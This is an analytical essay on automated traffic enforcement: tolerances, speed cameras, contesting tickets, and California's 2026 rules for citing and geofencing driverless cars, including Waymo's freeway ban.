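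A published tolerance addresses much of this argument. If a camera tickets only drivers going at least 10 miles an hour over the limit, lawmakers get the leniency they expected and no officer decides who deserves it. Drivers also know in advance what speed will get them a ticket, whereas on Van Doren's highway they have to guess, because it depends on who is on patrol. A fixed tolerance cannot make an exception for a trip to hospital, so the driver needs a person to appeal to.

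### Breaking a rule to change it

Hartzog and colleagues also worry that perfect enforcement would prevent the disobedience that has brought down unjust laws, citing Henry David Thoreau, Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Speeding is rarely a protest, but it can also show that a rule may need review. *Speed Limit* (2023) describes an Italian road where a large proportion of drivers exceeded the limit by a wide margin, and treats this as a reason for engineers to re-examine the limit. If cameras had forced everyone to slow down, nobody would have seen the mismatch between the limit and how people chose to drive.

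But an authority can learn that drivers think a limit is too low by asking them, or by recording speeds for a few weeks without fining anyone. Lax enforcement may even keep a bad limit in place, because drivers the police never stop have no reason to complain. Drivers do complain when a camera catches them. *Speeding into the Future*, in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, reports that voters rejected red-light or speed cameras in 39 of 43 local elections, and that 18 states and 36 cities have banned them. Those votes were about the cameras, though, not the limits.

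The case for leaving room to disobey is much stronger where people cannot vote a rule out. Iranian women who went out without headscarves changed what the state was willing to enforce, partly because the police could not penalise them all. People can still disobey a rule backed by a penalty if they accept the consequences. King and Gandhi went to prison, which drew attention to their causes. Physical prevention would have removed that option too. Hartzog told the conference that perfect prevention was more problematic than perfect enforcement.

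### Making an offence impossible

The claim that people must be free to do wrong in order to choose to do right applies only to preventing violations. A driver who slows down to avoid a ticket has still made a choice, even if fear of a fine is a poor motive. When a device keeps the car below the limit, the driver has no decision to make. Brownsword raises the same concern about technological management, arguing that people in a moral community should do the right thing because it is right. Hartzog and colleagues argue that a society in which nobody can break the law cannot call itself law-abiding.

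The legal scholar Michael Rich, whom Hartzog and colleagues quote, asked in 2013 which crimes governments should make impossible. He thought drunk driving was the most natural candidate because it requires a car, the law defines it by a measurement, and the harm is severe and widespread. He named speeding, running red lights and driving without a seat belt as possible next steps, followed by some internet crimes. Rich warned that making even drunk driving impossible would raise complicated constitutional and policy questions.

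An obvious reply is that the family of someone killed by a drunk driver gains nothing from the driver's freedom to choose. Someone whose car will not start after they have been drinking can still act well in other ways, for instance by arranging a lift home beforehand. Freedom to choose wrongly matters more where people disagree about whether an act is wrong, as they do about dress, than where almost everyone condemns it.

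A better reason to hesitate is that a barrier can also stop someone with a good excuse, such as a driver escaping a wildfire. Engineers can fit an override that lets the driver through and records its use. The rule is then enforced again by a penalty, which the driver can contest afterwards.

### What speed cameras achieve

Speed cameras prevent injuries, and any argument for lax enforcement has to outweigh that benefit. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) cites research in which fixed cameras cut fatal and injury crashes by 47% on major urban roads. Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* reports that cameras in New York reduced collisions and injuries within months, and that speeding violations then fell. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that drivers in Montgomery County, Maryland, were 62% less likely to exceed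 the limit by more than 10 miles an hour on roads with cameras.

Cities often put cameras where several crashes have just happened. Crashes at such places tend to fall after an unlucky year even without a camera, so simple before-and-after comparisons can exaggerate the benefit. The fall in speeding is harder to attribute to chance, and it is why one would expect fewer crashes.

A speed camera can slow traffic without ticketing everyone who breaks the limit, so its success is not evidence for enforcing limits perfectly. *Data Enforced* (2021) examined a camera in Washington, DC, on a road with a limit of 50 miles an hour. The camera ticketed only drivers going faster than 61. It ticketed 2.2% of passing vehicles in the first month and fewer than 1% after a year. By then it had brought the average speed down to 50. If speeds were spread evenly around that average, about half the drivers were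 still breaking the limit, and a program with no tolerance would have ticketed them all.

The size of a fine may matter less than the certainty of getting it. Economists who studied automatic speeding tickets found that receiving one reduced the share of later trips with speeding from about 30% to 20%, and that more than doubling the fine added little. A city could therefore keep fines low, so that people pay less for an occasional mistake.

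### Cameras that move

Drivers can slow down for a fixed camera and then speed up again, but cameras on buses, drones or phones could catch them almost anywhere. In 2015, Hartzog and colleagues cited speeding tickets issued automatically by drones as an early sign of automated enforcement. Supporters of automation point out that police have too few staff to stop speeders at the roadside.

Measuring a car's speed from a moving vehicle combines the errors of two measurements. Suppose a bus is travelling at 25 miles an hour and its sensor shows a car pulling away at 12. The software adds the two and gets 37. If each measurement could be off by up to 2, the car's true speed could be anywhere from 33 to 41. In a 30 zone with a tolerance of 5, the driver may or may not have been going fast enough for a ticket, so a mobile system needs a wider tolerance than a fixed one.

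A bus-mounted camera that catches cars in the bus lane has to identify which lane each car was in, and satellite positioning can be wrong by more than the width of a lane. The camera also has to distinguish a parked car from one that has stopped briefly for a pedestrian, which may take several seconds of video from a passing bus.

Even a rare error can account for many of the tickets. If a system wrongly flags one in every 1,000 law-abiding drivers and 2.2% of drivers are speeding, as in Washington at first, about one ticket in 23 is wrong. Once only 1% are speeding, it is one in 11. The share of wrong tickets rises because there are fewer real offenders to flag, even though the system is as accurate as before. An authority that checks how many of its tickets are wrong when it installs the cameras should therefore check again after drivers have slowed down.

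Officials can catch some of these mistakes before they send the tickets. In Modesto, California, the police officer Steve Silva spent a few hours each morning reviewing about 40 suspected red-light violations. He rejected around 20% of them, for reasons such as an unclear photo or a large vehicle hiding the line. Knightscope said in 2014 that its K5 robot could scan 1,500 number plates a minute. If one plate in 100 led to a suspected offence, the robot would produce 40 cases in under three minutes. A police force would have to hire more reviewers, limit the number of cases, or send out tickets that nobody had checked.

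Mobile enforcement is also unpopular. Support for a drone programme in Houston collapsed after a senior law enforcement official acknowledged that it might be used for traffic enforcement, according to the ACLU's *Extreme Traffic Enforcement*. In 2013 Iowa City drafted an ordinance that barred the use of cameras, plate readers and drones for traffic tickets unless an officer or parking attendant saw the offence and issued the ticket in person. Hartzog and colleagues praise this requirement as a way to keep people in the process. It also restores the officer's discretion, along with any bias in how the officer uses it.

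### What makes a ticket contestable

A driver can contest a ticket only by showing that the facts were wrong or that they had a good reason for the offence. To dispute the facts, the driver needs the time, the place and the camera image or sensor reading. Some Iranian women received dress warnings by text that gave none of these, so they had nothing specific to deny. The notice must also arrive while the driver can still remember the trip. Automatic tickets usually go to the car's registered owner, who needs a way to say if someone else was driving.

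A traffic camera may not show the reason for an offence. PIARC's *Law Enforcement* describes a driver who was fined after a camera recorded an illegal turn. The driver was letting an ambulance past, but it was behind the car and out of shot. An official cancelled the fine on appeal. A few seconds of video from before and after the turn would probably have prevented the ticket, which is a good argument for recording more than a single frame. Recording more conflicts with passers-by's interest in not being filmed, so the authority should delete the video once the time for appeals has passed.

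Some challenges concern the device itself. Schneier recounts in *AI and Microdirectives* that American courts have found serious flaws in breath-testing machines and their software, yet defendants have struggled to see the code. The few who obtained it usually needed years of costly litigation. No driver would go to that expense over a speeding fine, so a regulator has to test the software before use and publish the results. The rules in the code, such as the tolerance and the definition of a repeat offence, should also be public. The minute of driving in the table could bring a driver one ticket or 50, and a driver who got 50 could hardly argue that they should count as one without knowing how the program had counted.

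Some countries let a system issue fines without a human check, while others require an official to verify each one. A check does little good if the reviewer approves whatever the computer suggests, which people tend to do even when they suspect a fault. One sign of a real check is that the reviewer sometimes rejects cases, as Silva did with about eight a day.

Appealing a ticket also has to be worth the trouble. A machine can issue a ticket at almost no cost, but a driver who would lose a day's pay to dispute a $50 fine may sensibly pay it, even if it is wrong. Harry Surden, a law professor who moderated the West Point team's talk in 2013, pointed to YouTube's automatic copyright takedowns, which sometimes remove lawful videos, and said that appealing should be as easy as the takedown. For traffic tickets, that would mean letting drivers reply to the notice with a photo or a sentence of explanation,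 and requiring a person who can cancel the fine to read it.

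## California's rules for driverless cars

Automatic speeding tickets usually go to a car's registered owner, but until July 2026 police in California had no similar procedure for a driverless car they saw breaking a traffic rule. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. A new state law lets police report such offences to the car's manufacturer and lets emergency services order driverless cars out of an area.

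### No driver, no ticket

Under the old law, officers had to issue a ticket for a moving violation (an offence committed while driving, such as running a red light) to a licensed person, and it went on that person's record. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the California Department of Motor Vehicles, said this in the Los Angeles Times report *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. San Francisco's police were unsure whether they could cite a driverless car at all, according to *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of the bill that became the new law.

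The DMV's only way to act against a company was to take away its permit. In August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine that had its emergency lights on. The DMV left Cruise's permit in place, and Cruise voluntarily halved its San Francisco fleet after talking to the department.

The DMV also knew little about cars that stopped in the road without hitting anything. Companies with a permit to carry the public did not have to report such stops to the state. San Francisco learned of them from emergency callers, who described robotaxis blocking lanes for a few minutes to hours and drivers mounting the pavement to get round them.

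Under the April 2024 draft of Assembly member Phil Ting's bill, AB 1777, police would have cited the manufacturer. The manufacturer could have contested the citation, but after a conviction it would have had 60 days to fix the fault. The version that passed replaced the citation with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The governor signed it on 27 September 2024, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1777* (2024), and police could use the notices from 1 July 2026, after the DMV had written the detailed rules.

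California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out what happens when police stop a driverless car for an alleged offence. The officer must state their name and department, as at any traffic stop, and leave a notice where the car keeps its registration and insurance papers. The notice lists the alleged offence, time, place and number plate, and confirms that the software was driving. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed that the car was endangering people. The DMV can then ask for sensor data and video.

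After a traffic stop, the DMV therefore relies on the company to report its own car. Critics cited by Land Line, a trucking magazine, pointed out that AB 1777 did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to do so. The 2026 rules partly fill that gap by letting the DMV restrict or suspend a permit for breaking any of them, but the department can't act on a notice it doesn't know about. Police forces could solve this by sending it a copy of every notice. The rules require them to do so only when the officer has not stopped the car.

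### What a notice costs the company

A notice carries no fine and no points on a licence. Groveman said the DMV would review each incident and decide what the company had to do. If the company could not correct the problem, or kept breaking the rules, the DMV could restrict or suspend its permit. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* notes that the law sets no specific financial or criminal punishment for repeated notices. The rules also don't state how many notices would put a permit at risk, whereas human drivers in California can look up how many points would lose them their licence.

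The lack of a fine is probably the least important of these omissions. A few hundred dollars would mean little to Waymo, and other road users need the company to correct the software, which can improve the whole fleet, while a ticket influences one driver. But the final rules dropped the 60-day deadline for repairs. If a company took a year to stop its cars making illegal U-turns, the DMV would have to argue that the delay was unreasonable.

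In the redrafting, the company also lost the ability to contest the notice itself, though it can ask for a hearing if the DMV acts against its permit. A Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that California's regulators already supervise it closely.

### Thirty seconds to answer

When San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for help, and an emergency dispatcher spent nearly an hour on hold. The legislature had passed a law to address such problems 15 months earlier, but it had not yet taken effect.

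Since July, companies have had to staff a telephone line for emergency officials and answer calls within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice link so that a firefighter standing beside it can reach a remote worker within 30 seconds. That worker must be able to disable the car, move it as the firefighter directs, or let the firefighter move it. The DMV applies these requirements to vehicles under 10,001 pounds. The same package of rules opened California's roads to heavier driverless trucks.

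Under these rules, the dispatcher would have got through, but the cars might still have stalled. The 30-second limit covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from the cars to remote staff. Waymo could comply by keeping a separate team for emergency calls while the cars still waited for a response. Of the nearly 1,600 stoppages that day, only 64 (4%) ended with someone retrieving the car by hand, so most of the cars could still drive. They needed either more remote staff or software that could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop without first contacting remote staff.

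The rules now require companies to report every quarter how often their cars get stuck. These reports should show whether the next large power cut causes far fewer stoppages.

### An order to leave, step by step

Emergency officials, including police officers and emergency dispatchers, can also use an emergency geofencing message to clear driverless cars from an area. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* defines this as a message, sent by ordinary means of communication, that names a place, for instance by address, intersection or coordinates, and directs driverless cars to leave or avoid it because of an emergency.

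If a gas main breaks under a busy intersection, the city can send Waymo the order only if it has prepared in advance. An emergency official must first tell Waymo that the city wants to send such messages, and Waymo then has 30 business days, about six weeks, to explain how. A city that has never done this would have to use the telephone line.

At 5 p.m. the dispatcher tells Waymo where the closure is and that it will last two hours. Waymo has until 5:02 to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A car going 25 miles an hour covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so one several blocks away may drive in before the instruction reaches it. Cars inside the area then have to find a way out, and the others plan routes around it. The closure ends at 7 p.m. unless an official has extended it.

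FOX 11 reported that the company must get its cars out within two minutes, but the rule only requires it to direct them to leave by then. It sets no deadline for the cars to be gone, so firefighters can't assume that the street will be clear after two minutes. A strict deadline would sometimes be impossible to meet, because traffic or the emergency itself can hold a car up.

An earlier draft of the rules (California DMV, 2025) was stricter, barring driverless cars from the area until the agency that had closed it allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went further than AB 1777, and the department agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the draft, cars would have stayed out if the dispatcher was busy and forgot about the order, but now they may return at 7 p.m. while the gas is still leaking.

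In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV still describes the orders in stricter terms than the rule itself. It says that cars may not enter a closed area while the incident lasts, and that violations could lead to a restricted or suspended permit. But the rule only requires a company to send the direction on time, so a company whose car entered a closed area could reply that it had done so.

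The orders also cover less than Ting first proposed. His April 2024 draft listed construction zones and planned events among the reasons for sending an order. The final definition refers to an emergency, which probably excludes scheduled roadworks.

### When stopping is not safe

An order to leave doesn't work if the car can't move or its software prevents it from moving. In March 2026, after a gunman killed three people outside a bar in Austin, Texas, a Waymo stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 people went to hospital and that emergency workers had to steer the car away by hand. California's rules, which don't apply in Texas, address this situation by requiring a voice link and a way for emergency workers to move the car.

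The Waymo in Austin hit nobody, and by the industry's usual standard it may have behaved safely. Engineers program a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition" when it may not be able to drive safely. The car slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. They reason that a stopped car can't run into anything, and stopping is usually the right response to a broken sensor or a failing brake.

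The reasoning holds only if everyone else can adapt to a stationary car, and an ambulance in a narrow street can't. Drivers behind a car that stops suddenly may swerve into the next lane, as they did around stationary robotaxis during a power cut. Stopping lowers the car's own risk of a collision partly by passing risk to other people, and the software that decides to stop doesn't account for what the ambulance is carrying.

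This is worse with a fleet because the same uncertainty can stop many cars at once. Tandon and colleagues describe about ten robotaxis that stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023. During a storm in Austin the following year, several cars pulled over as designed, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Pulling over can also be dangerous. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to reach the kerb. Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver.

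Tandon and colleagues collected these cases from news reports, official letters and hearings, so the cases can't show how often stopping does harm. The many times a car prevented a crash by stopping would never have come up at a hearing. The cases do show that counting only collisions misses some of the harm.

Tandon and colleagues suggest that cars should learn to recognise people with authority over the road, such as police officers and construction workers, and follow their gestures and spoken instructions. Human drivers do this easily, helped by uniforms and eye contact. But a car that obeys anyone in a reflective vest will also obey a prankster wearing one. They also discuss guidance from remote staff, who could check who is giving the order, but this again requires enough staff to respond when many cars need help at once.

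### The closed lanes on Route 101

On freeways, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem and drove into construction zones they should have stayed out of. Engineers can't simply program a car to stop whenever it detects something unusual, because stopping in a live freeway lane is itself dangerous. According to Waymo's recall report to the NHTSA, a car might enter a construction zone at speed because it failed to recognise the zone, or because its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

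Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, by the following June federal records listed 13 cases in which its cars had entered closed construction areas, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix the cars had driven past ramp closure signs. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, then resumed the service later in the year.

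On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, for example while someone clears debris. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In a traffic break, officers give an order entirely through how they drive, and most human drivers understand it even if nobody has explained it to them.

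The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. It covers both testing and paid rides, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Groveman told KQED that the reason was "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

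The department could act this quickly because its new rules let it restrict a permit at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force meanwhile. To get it lifted, Waymo has to satisfy the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar hazards. The DMV has given no date for lifting the restriction.

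Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that nobody was hurt on Route 101. Its claim that the construction-zone problem was isolated is weak, given the 13 earlier entries and a recall. But Waymo went further than the order required by stopping freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

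### Waymo's crash record

Waymo defends itself mainly by citing its safety record. By its own analysis, its driverless cars have had 82% fewer crashes causing injury, and 95% fewer serious ones, than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June.

The comparison depends on how Waymo estimated what human drivers would have done, and the company has an interest in the result. But human drivers would have to be more than five times safer than Waymo assumes for the two to be equal.

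The figure may not address the DMV's complaint, because it counts only crashes. It leaves out cars that drive past a road crew without hitting anyone, or that delay an ambulance. It also averages over all the company's driverless miles, most of which were probably on city streets, since the public could not ride on freeways until November 2025. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse than them at one task, such as noticing that a ramp is closed.

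The ban may also make some passengers less safe, because they will take a car with a human driver instead. If Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways, a few of them may be hurt. The DMV could have reduced that risk with a narrower restriction, since its rules also allow it to cut a company's hours or fleet size. But road workers need cars to stay out of closed lanes at all hours, and the earlier measures had not achieved that. The order therefore seems proportionate, especially as Waymo can still operate on streets. It would be harder to defend if it stayed in place after good evidence that the problem had been fixed.

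### Who decides where the cars go

Waymo had drawn the first geofence itself, and the state's freeway ban in effect added another around a type of road. A company applying for a permit names the areas, roads, hours and conditions in which its cars will drive, and certifies that they can't drive themselves anywhere else. To add an area, it must apply again, pay $3,275 and normally test for 25,000 miles. The DMV can refuse, but these rules don't let it require a company to serve a neighbourhood the company has left out.

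| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| The company | The areas, roads and hours it applies for |
| DMV | Approval of those areas, and any later restriction |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Whether the company may charge passengers |
| Emergency officials | Temporary closures during an emergency |
| City council | Traffic rules for all vehicles, but not whether driverless cars may operate |

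Under the DMV's rules, a city receives written notice before service starts, listing the roads, start date, operating hours and a company contact. The city cannot refuse the service, although California's cities can decide whether delivery robots use their pavements. A city can still ban left turns at a junction for everyone, and driverless cars must obey the ban.

In January 2023 San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the commission to refuse Waymo permission to offer commercial service throughout the city, citing the emergency calls about blocked lanes. That August, the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge passengers across the city at all hours, and within a week Cruise's car collided with the fire engine. After the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo in November 2025, the company had to file a letter with the commission. Anyone may protest such a letter, and the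 commission decides how much weight to give the protest.

A 2024 bill, SB 915, would have required robotaxi services to get local authorisation before operating, but it did not become law. In September 2026, San Diego became the next city to test the limits of local authority, taking action that Newsweek called a crackdown on Waymo.

The practical case for state control is that cars cross city boundaries all the time. Waymo's Los Angeles service runs through dozens of cities. If each required its own permit, one council could cut a route in half, and the software would have to follow dozens of sets of rules, some written by officials with little technical help. Checking safety tests is also expensive, and it makes little sense for every city to repeat that work.

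The cities' case is that they deal with the consequences. City firefighters have to get around a stalled car, and city buses queue behind it. San Francisco also knew about the blockages long before the state did. The new quarterly reports should give the DMV better information, including where each car got stuck, but under the rules they go to the DMV, not to the city. Residents who object can write to state agencies, but they don't elect the heads of those agencies, and the city council they do elect has no power over the service.

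These positions are closer than they look, because a city could have a say over particular streets without having one over the whole service. Cities already impose geofences on shared electric scooters. The state could let a city request a standing closure, for instance outside a fire station or along a street that fills with children when school ends, and require the DMV to answer by a fixed date. The technology would not be an obstacle, since Waymo already has to be able to keep its cars out of a named area within minutes, but the system would run into difficulty if a council asked to close every street.

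Federal law could override some of California's rules. It forbids a state from setting its own safety standard for any aspect of a vehicle that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical. The NHTSA has issued no standards specifically for driverless cars, so the state's rules have little to conflict with yet, but the Assembly committee warned in 2024 that this could change. The requirement to fit each car with a two-way voice link would be more open to challenge on these grounds than the freeway ban, because it concerns how a manufacturer builds the car, while states have long decided who may drive on their roads.
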